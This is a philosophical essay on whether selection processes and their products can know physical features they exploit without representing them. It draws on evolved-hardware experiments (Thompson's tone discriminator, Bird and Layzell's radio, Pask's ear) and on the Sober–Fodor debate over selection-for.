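# Can a selection process know a physical feature that it exploits but does not represent?

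## The question and the terms it depends on

A sieve sorts stones by size, letting those narrower than its holes fall through, but no part of it measures a stone or represents its width. Natural selection also sorts, as do the computer procedures that engineers have modelled on it. These processes often produce organisms, circuits and programs that work only because of some physical fact about their surroundings, such as the strength of gravity or a stray electrical property of a chip, although nothing in the process or its result appears to represent that fact. Philosophers, biologists and engineers disagree about whether the process or its product can still count as knowing the fact. Their disagreement draws on epistemology (the theory of knowledge), the philosophy of biology and theories of how one thing can represent another.

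A selection process generates variants, keeps those that score or survive better, and starts each round from the survivors of the last, so small advantages can accumulate into an eye or a working circuit. The resulting organism, circuit or program is the product of selection. The psychologist Del Thiessen calls natural selection a screening process "akin to a sieve", one that leads toward no particular end. The comparison fits the sorting, but a sieve does not generate what it sorts or build on earlier rounds.

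### Three claims that cannot all be true

The question is hard because three claims about it are each easy to accept:

- Exploiting a feature is enough for knowing it.
- Knowing a feature requires representing it.
- Some selection processes, or their products, exploit features that they do not represent.

People who say that a swallow knows when to fly south usually judge by its success and have no theory about what is in its head. But knowing something requires getting it right, and it is hard to see how a thing that contains nothing about a subject could be right or wrong about it. Yet exploitation without representation seems to happen all the time, as when a sieve sorts grains by size without representing their size.

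Three claims cannot all be true. The first is that anything that exploits a feature knows it, the second is that anything that knows a feature represents it, and the third is that at least one thing exploits a feature it does not represent. The first two together imply that anything that exploits a feature represents it, which contradicts the third. Any two of the claims are consistent with each other.

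### How a genetic algorithm works

A genetic algorithm is a computer procedure modeled on natural selection. An engineer who wants a walking pattern for a six-legged robot, for example, might write each candidate pattern as a string of numbers, its genome, which gives the stride length and timing of every leg. She starts with fifty random strings. The computer tries each string on the robot, and a fitness function turns the result into a score, here the distance the robot covers in a straight line in one minute. High scorers become parents more often than low scorers. (Under rank-based selection, the odds depend on a string's rank, not on how far ahead its score is.) Crossover cuts two parent strings at the same point and joins the front of one to the back of the other. Mutation changes a few numbers at random, and elitism copies the best strings unchanged into the next generation so that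 they aren't lost by chance. The computer scores the new strings and repeats the cycle, perhaps for hundreds of generations.

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a procedure of this kind, with single-point crossover, rank-based selection and elitism. Layzell ran it on real transistors, and its results included a radio, which nobody had intended to produce. The loop handles only strings and scores. If the floor under the robot slopes a little to the left, the slope affects the scores, and therefore which strings survive, whether or not the engineer or her program mentions it.

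### Exploiting, representing and knowing

Something exploits a feature if it succeeds because the feature is present and would do worse or fail if the feature changed. Suppose the winning gait takes slightly longer strides on the left, which steers the robot to the right and cancels the drift down the slope. On a level floor, the robot would walk in a curve. This change in behavior is enough to show that the gait exploits the slope, so nobody needs to examine the robot's internals to find out.

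Representing asks for more. A representation is an internal state that stands for something, that the system uses as standing for it, and that can be wrong about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports that many philosophers treat the capacity for error as essential, and gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The person's state stands for cats, its target on this occasion is paper, and the mismatch is the mistake. (Where such a standard of correctness comes from is the business of theories of representation, several of which look for it in selection itself.)

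A sieve has nothing comparable. If its mesh stretches from ten millimetres to twelve, it sorts stones at twelve, but it has not misrepresented any of them. A "10 mm" label on the frame would become false, but the manufacturer made that claim. However, Active Archives' *all sieves are shadows of the substances they sort*, an excerpt on sieves ranging from holes in the ground to spam filters, holds that a sieve must take on features of what it sorts, if only as "inverses" of them. This is partly right, since an observer can tell from the mesh which stones will pass. But the mesh fits the stones as a footprint fits the foot that made it, and that kind of fit cannot be mistaken.

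"Knowing" has at least three senses that bear on the question. The sense philosophers have studied most is knowing that something is the case. On the traditional analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets it out, a person knows that p when p is true, the person believes p, and the person is justified in believing it. Few epistemologists now think these conditions are sufficient, though most still think each is necessary. The dispute is nearly always about whether something knows that a feature is there, for example that the floor slopes, even though "knowing a feature" sounds more like knowing a person.

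Know-how is what people have when they know how to ride a bicycle or dance the tango, the latter an example from *Knowing How* (Cath 2019). On the traditional view, which Cath traces to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, know-how is some kind of ability or complex disposition, not a form of knowing that something is the case. But not every performance draws on know-how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* uses Ryle's contrast between a clumsy person who tumbles by accident and a clown who tumbles on purpose. Their movements may be alike, but only the clown is using knowledge of how to tumble.

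A third sense of knowledge requires no knower. In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, the philosopher of science Karl Popper (1968) argued that scientific knowledge consists of theories, problems and arguments, which exist in books and journals regardless of who believes them. He called this "knowledge without a knower". His example is a set of logarithm tables that a computer has calculated and printed and that nobody ever opens. Popper held that every figure in the tables is objective knowledge, provided that somebody could in principle decipher it. But the tables still represent something, since each figure stands for a logarithm and could be a misprint, so the example doesn't support the claim that a stretched sieve has knowledge without representation.

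### Tracked and background features

An old-fashioned room thermostat contains a strip of two metals, often brass and steel, bonded face to face. Brass expands more than steel as it warms, so the strip curls, and at a set amount of curl it breaks an electrical contact and the heating goes off. To a good approximation,

curl = c × (a₁ − a₂) × (T − T₀),

where T is the temperature of the room, T₀ is the temperature at which the strip lies flat, a₁ and a₂ are the rates at which brass and steel expand per degree, and c depends on the thickness and stiffness of the strip.

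In ordinary use only T varies. Temperature is a tracked feature of the thermostat, meaning an exploited feature that varies and to which some internal state or output responds. The difference between a₁ and a₂ is a background feature. The thermostat depends on it just as much. If both layers were steel, the strip would never curl and the heating would never go off. But the difference stays constant, and no part of the device needs to respond to it. For a product of selection, the background features are the exploited features that stayed constant during selection, like the slope under the robot.

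The equation also shows why the curl cannot indicate the background feature. Halving the difference between the metals and doubling the rise in temperature leaves the curl unchanged. The contact breaks in both cases, although in one of them the room is far too hot. A comment under Alex Flint's *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, a 2021 post in a series that looks for a physical definition of knowledge, makes the general point in terms borrowed from economics. It treats lack of information as a constraint on an agent that could otherwise choose a separate action for every possible world. The agent must act the same way in any two worlds it cannot distinguish. A medieval smith who cannot tell two kinds of iron apart, for example, has to work them the same way. The thermostat is in the smith's position with regard to its own metals, but not the warmth of the room.

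A process can track a feature without representing it. Whether a stone passes through a sieve depends on the stone's width, so the sieve tracks width, with gravity and the stiffness of the mesh as background conditions. But the sieve doesn't represent width, because it has no internal state that could be wrong about it.

Selection leaves many conditions unrepresented because detecting a condition that never changes brings no advantage. A tilt sensor, for example, would not improve the robot's score on a floor with a constant slope. Bird and Layzell call the steady conditions that an evolving circuit can use "environmental invariants", and stress that the experimenter need not specify any of them beforehand. They add that circuits that rely on very particular conditions do not always work elsewhere, and compare them with organisms in niches of low variability, where narrow specialists do well.

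The claim that a process can exploit a feature without representing it is therefore most secure for background features, because nothing inside or at the output changes when they do. When a feature is tracked, something does change with it, and one can argue about whether that amounts to a representation.

### Which claim each position gives up

Most epistemologists would deny that exploiting a feature is enough for knowing it. On the orthodox view, knowing something requires believing it, and a stride pattern is not a belief. A simpler objection does not depend on any theory of belief. The gait that exploits the slope also exploits gravity, the friction of the floor and the chemistry of the battery. If exploiting were enough, the robot would know about all of them, and a sieve would know about gravity. Anyone who thinks exploiting is enough has to accept these consequences or find a principled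 way to rule some of them out.

Others give up the requirement of representation. Navarro's *Knowing how to* (2021) describes anti-intellectualists about know-how as holding that knowledge is not always oriented towards forming true representations. The object of know-how is an activity, though, which limits how much this view helps with knowledge of a physical feature. A robot might know how to walk across this floor and know nothing about the slope, just as most cyclists know nothing about the mechanics that keep them upright. Popper goes further. He counts "certain inborn dispositions to act" as knowledge in the subjective sense, and he describes the organs and behaviour of animals and plants as tentative solutions to problems, biological analogues of theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* traces that field largely to Konrad Lorenz, Donald Campbell,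 Popper and Stephen Toulmin. Some other writers in the field count adaptation itself as knowledge. But Popper's own word is "analogues", and an analogue of a theory may lack what makes a theory knowledge.

The remaining option is to deny that anything exploits a feature without representing it. Some control theorists argue that a system must contain a model of its surroundings to regulate them well. An easier option is to loosen the notion of representation. One commenter on Flint's *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021) proposes that a thing knows a fact if and only if it contains a sufficiently simple representation of it, and accepts that a rock knows about human affairs, because light reflected from people leaves minute traces in its surface. If representation is that common, the sloping floor is no longer a problem case. But the traces in the rock do not misrepresent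 anything, and a notion of knowledge that covers every rock gives no reason to single out the products of selection.

### Four candidates for the knower

The answer to "Did it know about the slope?" depends on what "it" refers to. "It" could be the search process, the population of genomes that stores the search's results, the finished product, or the human who set up the search.

Suppose the robot's engineer believes that her sloping floor is level. She may have no idea why the winning gait is lopsided. *When machines breed* (2004), a Salon report on self-designing hardware, says that such devices do their job "even if humans have no idea how they do it". The search program has no better claim to know about the slope, because its code is the same after the run as before, and the same code would have favoured another gait on another floor.

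By the end, nearly every genome in the population gives the left legs longer strides. A visitor who knew the robot's dimensions could estimate the slope from that asymmetry, much as Popper's imagined reader could decipher the tables. The estimate would be shaky, since a weak motor on the left side could have led to the same genomes. The finished robot has at most an ability to walk straight on this floor, because it follows a fixed pattern of strides and no state inside it would change if someone levelled the floor.

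In an altered version of the set-up, the engineer tilts the floor to a different angle in each trial and gives the robot a tilt sensor, and selection favours controllers that adjust the strides to the sensor's reading. This time the engineer knows about the slope, because she sets it. The robot arguably represents the slope, because it has an internal state that varies with the slope, guides its legs and can misdirect them if the sensor works loose. The genomes now carry a rule for coping with whatever angle comes up, rather than a trace of any particular angle. Of the four candidates, only the search program has the same relation to the slope as before.

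Nature has no engineer, so three candidates for the knower remain, and people often switch between them in ordinary talk. We credit the process when we say "Evolution discovered flight" and the product when we say "the swallow knows when to leave". Bird and Layzell also credit the product when they write of their radio's "knowledge of" the world. Showing that one candidate knows something does not yet show that the others do.

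## Evolved circuits that used unspecified physical effects

The best-known product of selection that depends on an unspecified physical effect is a circuit that tells two tones apart. Thompson describes in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* how he evolved it at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s. He used intrinsic hardware evolution, in which a genetic algorithm scores each candidate circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation. Each candidate is therefore subject to all of the chip's physics, including effects that a programmer might have left out of a simulation.

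### A tone discriminator without a clock

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells that a computer can rewire by writing bits into the chip's memory. Each cell can compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND or OR, and can exchange signals with its neighbors to the north, east, south and west. Thompson used only a 10 × 10 corner of the 64 × 64 grid. Each cell took 18 bits to configure, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit and served as its genome. No string could damage the chip, so he did not have to forbid any.

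The circuit had to hold its output at 5 volts for one of two tones, 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and at 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally provide a clock, or a resistor and capacitor, for timing the input, but Thompson's circuits had neither. A signal takes a few nanoseconds to pass through a cell, while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts a million nanoseconds, so a hundred cells had to distinguish tones that were far slower than the cells themselves. Thompson reports that many people thought this could not be done.

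He started with fifty random strings and repeatedly applied the usual elitism, rank-based selection, crossover and mutation. On average, the top-ranked string had twice as many offspring as the middle one. Crossover had a probability of 0.7, and mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

To score a string, the computer loaded it onto the chip and fed in ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in an order that it reshuffled every time. An integrator, which adds up voltage over time, gave a reading for each tone. The score was proportional to

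| k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |,

so a circuit did well if its average output voltage differed between the two tones, in either direction. An earlier scoring method, which looked only at whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, had failed. Thompson stresses that the score has to reward very small improvements.

The constants k₁ and k₂ (1/30,730.746 and 1/30,527.973) differ slightly because the integrator's readings varied a little with frequency. When both constants were 1, this variation allowed a useless circuit that connected its input directly to its output to score above zero, and the search could not get past such circuits. Thompson therefore tuned the constants until a direct connection scored zero. The search had been exploiting a physical effect in his measuring equipment, and he could correct for it because he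 had noticed it.

None of the fifty starting circuits could do the task. The best of them put out a constant 5 volts and scored above zero only because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit's output was a rough copy of its input. At generation 650, it held the output high for the 1 kHz tone, apart from occasional dips, but still copied the 10 kHz tone. By generation 1,100, the high output was almost perfectly steady.

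Then this neat behavior disappeared. At generation 1,400 the output was mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with irregular waveforms. Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 2,800 the two outputs had swapped, which did not affect the score because it ignores which frequency produces the high output, and only some rapid glitches in the 10 kHz response remained. The output looked perfect at generation 3,500, although rare spikes persisted until about generation 4,100. Thompson ran the search to generation 5,000 and saw no further change. The whole experiment took two to three weeks, at about five seconds per circuit.

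The waveforms look absurd only to someone who expects digital logic. A logic gate is a small group of transistors with so much amplification that they normally sit fully on or fully off, which engineers read as 1 and 0. Between those states the voltage varies continuously, and designers take care that this does not affect how the circuit works. An evolved circuit could score well without such care. "Evolution does not 'know' that this was the intention of the designers," Thompson writes, with his own quotation marks around "know".

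### Cells with no wire to the output

To find out which of the hundred cells the final circuit needed, Thompson first traced every route through the wiring that could lead to the output. Only about half of the circuit lay on such a route.

He then ran an experiment, because a wiring diagram is not enough to tell which cells affect performance. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it (fixed its output at 0 or 1) and scored the circuit again, over a longer period than during evolution to catch small losses. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell clamped and tried another. Some cells in the top-left corner each contributed so little that the program clamped them all, although clamping them together clearly reduced performance. Thompson checked by hand which of those cells mattered, watching an oscilloscope (which plots voltage against time) for several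 minutes after each change.

With as many cells clamped as the circuit could tolerate, thirty-two were left. Some of these had no wired path by which they could influence the output. Clamping one of the unwired cells in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. But clamping one at the bottom right degraded the circuit severely, even though the result that this cell computed went nowhere. (Two working connections did pass through the same cell on their way elsewhere.)

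Thompson suggested that the unwired cells affected their immediate neighbors through the shared power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which. Bird and Layzell later attributed the circuit's timing to a subtle analog property, "possibly parasitic capacitance", meaning the small, unintended capacity of a chip's parts to store charge. The clamping test is good evidence that the circuit exploits some such effect, but even the people who studied the circuit most closely could only guess which one.

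A human designer would have struggled to use the effect on purpose. Thompson points out that the designer would have to solve equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon at every stage of the design. Engineers avoid this by dividing a system into parts, restricting how the parts can interact, and treating each part as a unit with a known function. Clocks and separate modules are examples of these restrictions. A genetic algorithm that scores real hardware doesn't need to solve the equations, so it can do without the restrictions and can use interactions that a designer would have suppressed.

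### Changing the frequency, the temperature and the place

Selection had involved only two frequencies, but the finished circuit also separated high tones from low ones at other frequencies. With the chip's case at 31.2 °C, about its temperature during the run, the output was a steady 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any tone below 1.6 kHz. Between those frequencies, the output alternated between the two voltages and was at 0 volts more of the time as the frequency fell.

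Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and separately cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. Both changes shifted the whole frequency response. On the hot chip, the output for the 10 kHz tone dipped to 0 volts for a small part of the time, and on the cold chip, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes pulsed up to 5 volts. This did not surprise him, because the circuit's timing depended entirely on the natural behavior of its components, and resistance, capacitance and delay all change with temperature. The circuit worked perfectly within the range of about 10 °C that the population had been exposed to during the run.

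He also wanted to know whether the circuit depended on the peculiarities of one chip, since no two chips have exactly the same delays and capacitances. He tested this by loading the final population onto a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip, rather than onto a second chip. The circuit that had been fittest did about 7% worse there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations in the new region (about seven hours of scoring at five seconds a circuit), performance was perfect again. When he moved this new population back to the original corner, the circuit that had been fittest again lost fitness, and a different one behaved perfectly.

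So the fittest circuit did depend on its patch of silicon, but not completely, and the population was varied enough to cope with the move. Thompson planned to reduce this dependence by scoring each circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that features that had been constant would vary. A circuit could pass this test either by responding to the variation, like the robot with the tilt sensor, or by using only effects that are the same everywhere, and his score would not distinguish between the two.

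### Repeating the experiment on modern chips

For a long time this work was hard to repeat, because Xilinx discontinued the chip soon after Thompson's experiment and manufacturers stopped publishing which configuration bit controlled what. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40, whose configuration format other people had reverse-engineered. They evolved unclocked circuits on a block of 96 cells, with populations of 50, for 100 generations. One task was to make the output voltage swing as much as possible, and another was to produce pulses at a set frequency.

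Both searches raised the scores, though the best pulse circuit was unsteady and could miss its target by up to 100 Hz. It depended on its surroundings much more than Thompson's circuit did. When Whitley and colleagues loaded it onto three other chips of the same model, two gave no measurable output and one pulsed at roughly 30 kHz, a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by orders of magnitude until the output dropped to nothing, and the circuit worked normally again when the chip cooled. After the chip was refrigerated to 7 °C, the circuit did not start for several minutes, until the chip had nearly warmed up.

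These temperatures were far more extreme than Thompson's, and the circuit was already unreliable, so the two sets of results are hard to compare directly. But chips of the same model do differ. Whitley and colleagues also loaded a simple hand-designed oscillator, a loop of gates, onto four of them, and its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a difference of almost 6%. A search that scores circuits on a single chip therefore has plenty of chip-specific detail to exploit.

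They were still working on the tone discriminator when they published. A year later, the conference paper *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported success with the discriminator on the same kind of modern chip, using a set-up that could load more than 130 times as many configurations per second as earlier approaches. Thompson's basic result therefore does not depend on an oddity of one 1990s chip.

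### The evolved radio

The circuit in Thompson's experiment received its input from the experimenter, but the radio mentioned earlier had no such input. Paul Layzell had built an "evolvable motherboard", a board with about 1,500 electronic switches that a computer could open or close to connect whatever components he plugged in. He plugged in ten transistors and set out to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second (25 kHz). Ordinary oscillators get their timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, but Layzell wanted one without capacitors.

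Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. In preliminary runs, when he rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of actual oscillation, the search had nothing to build on. He therefore decided to reward any output of large amplitude, even noise. The score, as Bird and Layzell give it, was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

when f was above 60 Hz, and just a when it was not. Here a is the average amplitude, f is the average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among twenty samples, and k is a scaling constant. The ratio f_min / f_max is 1 for a perfectly steady signal and smaller for an unsteady one. The last bracket is largest when f equals the target. The 60 Hz limit kept the circuits from earning credit for mains hum, which in Britain is at 50 Hz. Layzell had thus foreseen one stray signal and shut it out.

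Ten of his twenty runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. These circuits were as hard to explain as the tone discriminator. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and a simulation did not oscillate even though it included all the stray capacitance the experimenters expected.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. An oscilloscope showed that they produced a weak signal, of 10 to 50 millivolts, whose frequency jumped about. Bird and Layzell conclude that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from PCs in the laboratory. The twenty samples took only two milliseconds in total, and the signal was steady enough over that time for the circuits to score well. Selection acts on the score, so it favoured these circuits even though they failed as oscillators.

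A radio needs an aerial and, because the signal is so faint, an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks printed on the board served as the aerial. They led to an open switch with an impedance (opposition to current) of at least 100 million ohms. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose and stayed up when someone brought a hand near, and fell again if the person was earthed. That fits an input sensitive enough to pick up radio waves. The evidence would be stronger if Bird and Layzell had reported switching off the PCs, the most direct test of whether the circuits exploited them.

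*Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, describes the experiment for a journal of art and science. The journal's editors changed the text to read "We achieved this", which implied that the experimenters had turned the tracks into an aerial. The journal later corrected this to "The circuits achieved this". The correction matters because the radio would have been ordinary engineering if the experimenters had chosen the aerial themselves.

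### An oscilloscope and a soldering iron

In earlier experiments, Layzell had evolved circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them. An oscilloscope lets a tiny current through, and these circuits were using it as a path to 0 volts. A simulation supports this explanation. When Layzell simulated the circuit with a resistance in place of the oscilloscope, it worked.

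Bird and Layzell describe oscillators that stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench from the mains, despite good power supplies and heavy filtering. When the experimenters loaded the circuit onto the board again, however, it ran whether the iron was on or off. It worked only if the computer set the board's switches in the original order, perhaps because that sequence left a charge somewhere that started the oscillation.

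The circuit exploited the order of the switches, by the definition applied to the robot's slope, because changing the order made it fail. It did not exploit the iron. Unplugging the iron probably sent a brief disturbance through the power supply that knocked the circuit out of its working state, much as a bump can stop a pendulum clock. A device's failure after something changes is therefore only a first clue that it depended on that thing. One has to restart the device under the new conditions and see whether it works.

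### Pask's electrochemical ear

Bird and Layzell regard their radio as only the second device to have acquired a new sense in the way that evolving organisms do. The first was the work of Gordon Pask, a British pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to Bird and Di Paolo's *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, Pask and another cybernetician, Stafford Beer, grew the device one night in 1956 or 1957.

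Pask put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a current through them. Threads of metallic iron grow between the electrodes where the current is strongest. A thread conducts better than the solution around it, so it attracts more current and tends to last, while a thread that carries no current dissolves. A growing thread sends out slender branches in many directions, and most of them dissolve, leaving the one along the path of greatest current. The threads compete because the total current is limited. This is a selection process in a broad sense, because variants form and those that carry current persist, although there are no genomes or generations.

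Beer and Pask had already cut pieces out of threads and watched them grow back. For a harder test, they asked whether the dish could come to respond to sound, though it had no part designed to detect sound. They connected electrodes to an output they could monitor and rewarded the dish with more current, which allows more growth but does not specify what should grow. Then they hung a microphone out of the window and fed in the traffic noise of Baker Street. "It's growing an ear," Pask said, as Beer remembered it. Pask also trained a network of threads to respond to a 50 Hz tone and then to distinguish it from a 100 Hz tone, which took about half a day. He reported other networks that detected magnetism and differences in acidity.

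The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for the circuits. The description of that night comes from what Beer wrote over forty years later, when he could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the dish. Bird and Di Paolo lack clear details of the experiments and know of no independent replication. The principle is plausible, since vibration, temperature, chemistry and magnetic fields all affect how the threads grow. Nobody can tell from these records how well the ear discriminated or how reliably someone else could grow one.

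### Sorting the exploited features

The features that these devices exploited divide fairly cleanly into tracked and background features.

| Product | Tracked feature | Background features |
|---|---|---|
| Tone discriminator | Frequency of the input | Electrical properties of its part of the chip |
| Evolved oscillators | None reported | Properties of the individual transistors; for one circuit, the order in which the computer set the switches |
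| Circuit that failed without the oscilloscope | None reported | The path to 0 volts through the oscilloscope |
| Evolved radio | The radio signal as it varies from moment to moment | PCs switched on nearby; the tracks and the open switch that formed the aerial |
| Pask's ear | Sound | The chemistry by which threads grow and dissolve |

The radio shows that a single source can supply features of both kinds. The circuit's output follows the signal from the PCs as it rises and falls. But working PCs were always present in the laboratory, so the selection process never compared a room with PCs to a room without them.

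Temperature is harder to classify because it varied during Thompson's run and affects the tone discriminator's output, as a tracked feature would. The circuit succeeded, though, because the temperature stayed within limits, which is a background feature, and not because the chip was at 29 °C or at 33 °C. Outside those limits, the circuit has the same difficulty as the thermostat. On the hot chip a 10 kHz tone makes the output dip now and then, as a tone slightly below 4.5 kHz does at the normal temperature, so nobody could tell from the output alone whether the chip was hot or the tone was below 4.5 kHz.

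The unwired cells are harder to classify because nobody knows how they work. If they act through stray coupling, the coupling itself is a background feature of the chip, but the voltages it transmits may well vary with the tone. Whether any of those voltages represents the tone depends on what counts as a representation.

### Epistemic autonomy

Bird and Layzell claim that the radio, like Pask's ear, "determined the nature of its relation to, and knowledge of, the world". They base this on an idea from Peter Cariani, who has written at length about Pask's device. Cariani (1998) argues that a device's sensors fix which differences in the world it can respond to. Suppose a machine has to learn to sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones but measures only weight and length. If ripeness shows only in the color, no amount of learning will help, because the machine doesn't measure color. A person has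 to notice the problem and add a color sensor. A device that could build the sensor itself would need its designer less. Cariani calls this independence epistemic autonomy, and a device has more of it the more it determines what kinds of input it receives.

His natural example is the immune system, which constantly makes many kinds of antibodies and produces more of those that bind well to an invader. Antibodies are molecular sensors, so this selection process makes sensors within a single lifetime. Cariani wrote in 1998 that Pask's assemblages were apparently the only artifacts so far to have found for themselves which features mattered for a task.

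Bird and colleagues explain the difference with an analogy to spelling. A learning robot with fixed sensors can form new words from the alphabet it has, whereas a device that makes its own sensors adds letters. Like Bird and Layzell, they list three properties shared by the radio and the ear that make new sensors possible: both devices operate in the physical world, their parts have no fixed function, and those parts are sensitive to many kinds of disturbance. Bird and Layzell infer that simulating the evolution of a new sensor is practically impossible, because a programmer must decide in advance how the simulated world can affect the simulated device. In their later paper, Bird and colleagues are more cautious about computation in general and consider it undecided whether a purely computational process can generate such novelty.

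The tone discriminator had little autonomy of this kind, despite its unusual physics. Thompson decided that it should respond to tones and chose where they would enter the chip, so selection determined only how the circuit told them apart. Pask's ear had more autonomy because nobody designed the threads that responded to sound, although the experimenters had decided to reward a response to sound. With the radio, nobody had thought of the feature that the circuit came to respond to.

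On the other hand, the ear changed its own structure, while the finished radio was one setting of the switches. The whole arrangement of genetic algorithm, score and board turned the tracks into an aerial over many generations, so if anything in that experiment determined its own inputs, it was this arrangement and not the radio.

Braccini (2024) says in *Metasensor* that the artificial evolution of sensors has progressed little since Pask and Thompson, mainly because it is hard to make a sensor's physical material change. He proposes instead giving a robot an additional layer with a wide range of general-purpose sensors, perhaps including one that picks up electric fields from 10 MHz to 26.5 GHz. Adaptive software would search for useful ways to combine the sensors' signals before passing them to the robot's existing controller. He has not yet tested the idea. It would be a compromise compared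 with the radio, because the designer still chooses the sensors, even if nobody decides what their signals will be good for.

The word "knowledge" in Bird and Layzell's claim also needs care, because epistemic autonomy is about who or what determined which inputs a device has. A bought microphone and an ear that nobody designed may carry the same information about a sound, and the lack of a designer doesn't give the ear a better claim to know about the sound. The idea applies only to tracked features, because it concerns sensors. The circuit that needed its switches set in a particular order had no sensor for that order, and it would have failed without any internal sign of what had gone wrong.

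## Whether selection without a mind can pick out one feature from another

A PC that gives off radio waves also gives off heat. The PCs in the laboratory where the radio evolved presumably gave off both all the time, so no circuit was exposed to the waves without the heat. If a selection process cannot distinguish two such features, it is hard to say that it knows either one. Philosophers have argued at length about a similar problem in biology, namely whether natural selection can favor one trait of an organism and not another when the two always occur together.

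### Selection of green balls, selection for small ones

Much of the argument concerns a toy that the philosopher Elliott Sober described in 1984. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010) explains that the toy contains balls of three sizes and several disks, one above another, with large holes in the top disk and smaller holes in each disk below. The largest balls are all red, the medium ones all yellow and the smallest all green. If someone turns the toy upside down and shakes it, all the balls move to one end. If they then turn it the right way up and shake it again, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow ones settle in the middle and the green ones fall to the bottom.

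Every ball at the bottom is both green and small, but it got there only because it is small. A small red ball would have fallen too, and a large green one would have stayed at the top. Sober therefore says that there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness.

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, gives matching definitions for organisms. There is selection of a trait when the individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, whatever the reason. There is selection for a trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. If animals with hearts leave more offspring than animals without them, there is selection of both pumping and thumping, but presumably selection only for pumping.

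In a 2007 essay in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor describes silver foxes that were bred for tameness over some thirty generations. The foxes also came to have floppy ears and short, curly tails, although the breeders were selecting only for tameness.

### The argument that only a mind or a law could separate them

Fodor thinks the breeders make all the difference. They had tameness in mind, and anyone who wants to know what they were selecting for can ask them. Nobody can ask natural selection. Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini built this worry into an attack on the theory of natural selection in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). With "T" and "T*" for two traits that always occur together in some population, the argument runs roughly as follows:

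1. If there was selection for T but not for T*, then certain claims about situations that never arose must be true, such as "if T and T* had come apart, T would have spread and T* would not".
2. Only two things could make such claims true: the intentions of a mind that does the selecting, or laws about which traits win.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no laws about which traits win.
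5. So it is false that there was selection for T but not for T*.

Fodor's *Against Darwinism* uses frogs to illustrate the need for claims about situations that never arose. A frog snaps at flies, and a fly is also a small black dot in front of the frog. Where nearly all such dots are flies, a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at black dots get the same food. The claim that there was selection for catching flies implies that snapping would not have helped frogs in a pond where the dots were airgun pellets.

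A mind could determine what the selection was for. Fodor imagines a grandmother who breeds zinnias for market, where the plants with the most elaborate roots happen to fetch the best prices. She selects for price because that is what she has in mind, and she would have kept rootless zinnias if they had sold better. So could a law, because laws cover possible cases as well as actual ones. But Fodor doubts there are laws about which traits win. Being green helps an animal on a green background but not on a brown one, and there are plenty of both large and small animals.

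Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that there is a fact about whether hearts spread because they pump or because they thump, although their conclusion, taken at face value, implies otherwise. In their replies to critics in the paperback edition, they call it preposterous to deny that one of the two traits causes success, or that scientists can find out which. Their objection is that natural selection cannot draw this distinction. As Fodor wrote in the London Review of Books, "Selection doesn't focus: it just happens." It cannot look inside an organism, run an experiment or consult a builder. It can only respond to correlations between traits and success, and two traits that always occur together are equally correlated with success.

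Sober thinks that anyone who accepts that the heart's pumping causes success and its thumping does not must also accept that there was selection for pumping and not for thumping, because "selection for" is a causal notion by definition.

### Do the steps hold?

Both sides accept that selection has no mind, and Sober also accepts, with small refinements, that "selection for" implies claims about situations that never arose. The remaining dispute is over whether only minds or laws could make such claims true, and whether there are any suitable laws.

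The toy is a counterexample to the first of these. It has no mind, and we don't need a general law about colored balls, because the sizes of the holes are enough to make it true that a large green ball would have stayed at the top. Fodor concedes this in a note to *Against Darwinism*, where he says that the structure of a similar device makes such claims true. Sober asks why nature should not contain mechanisms that do the same.

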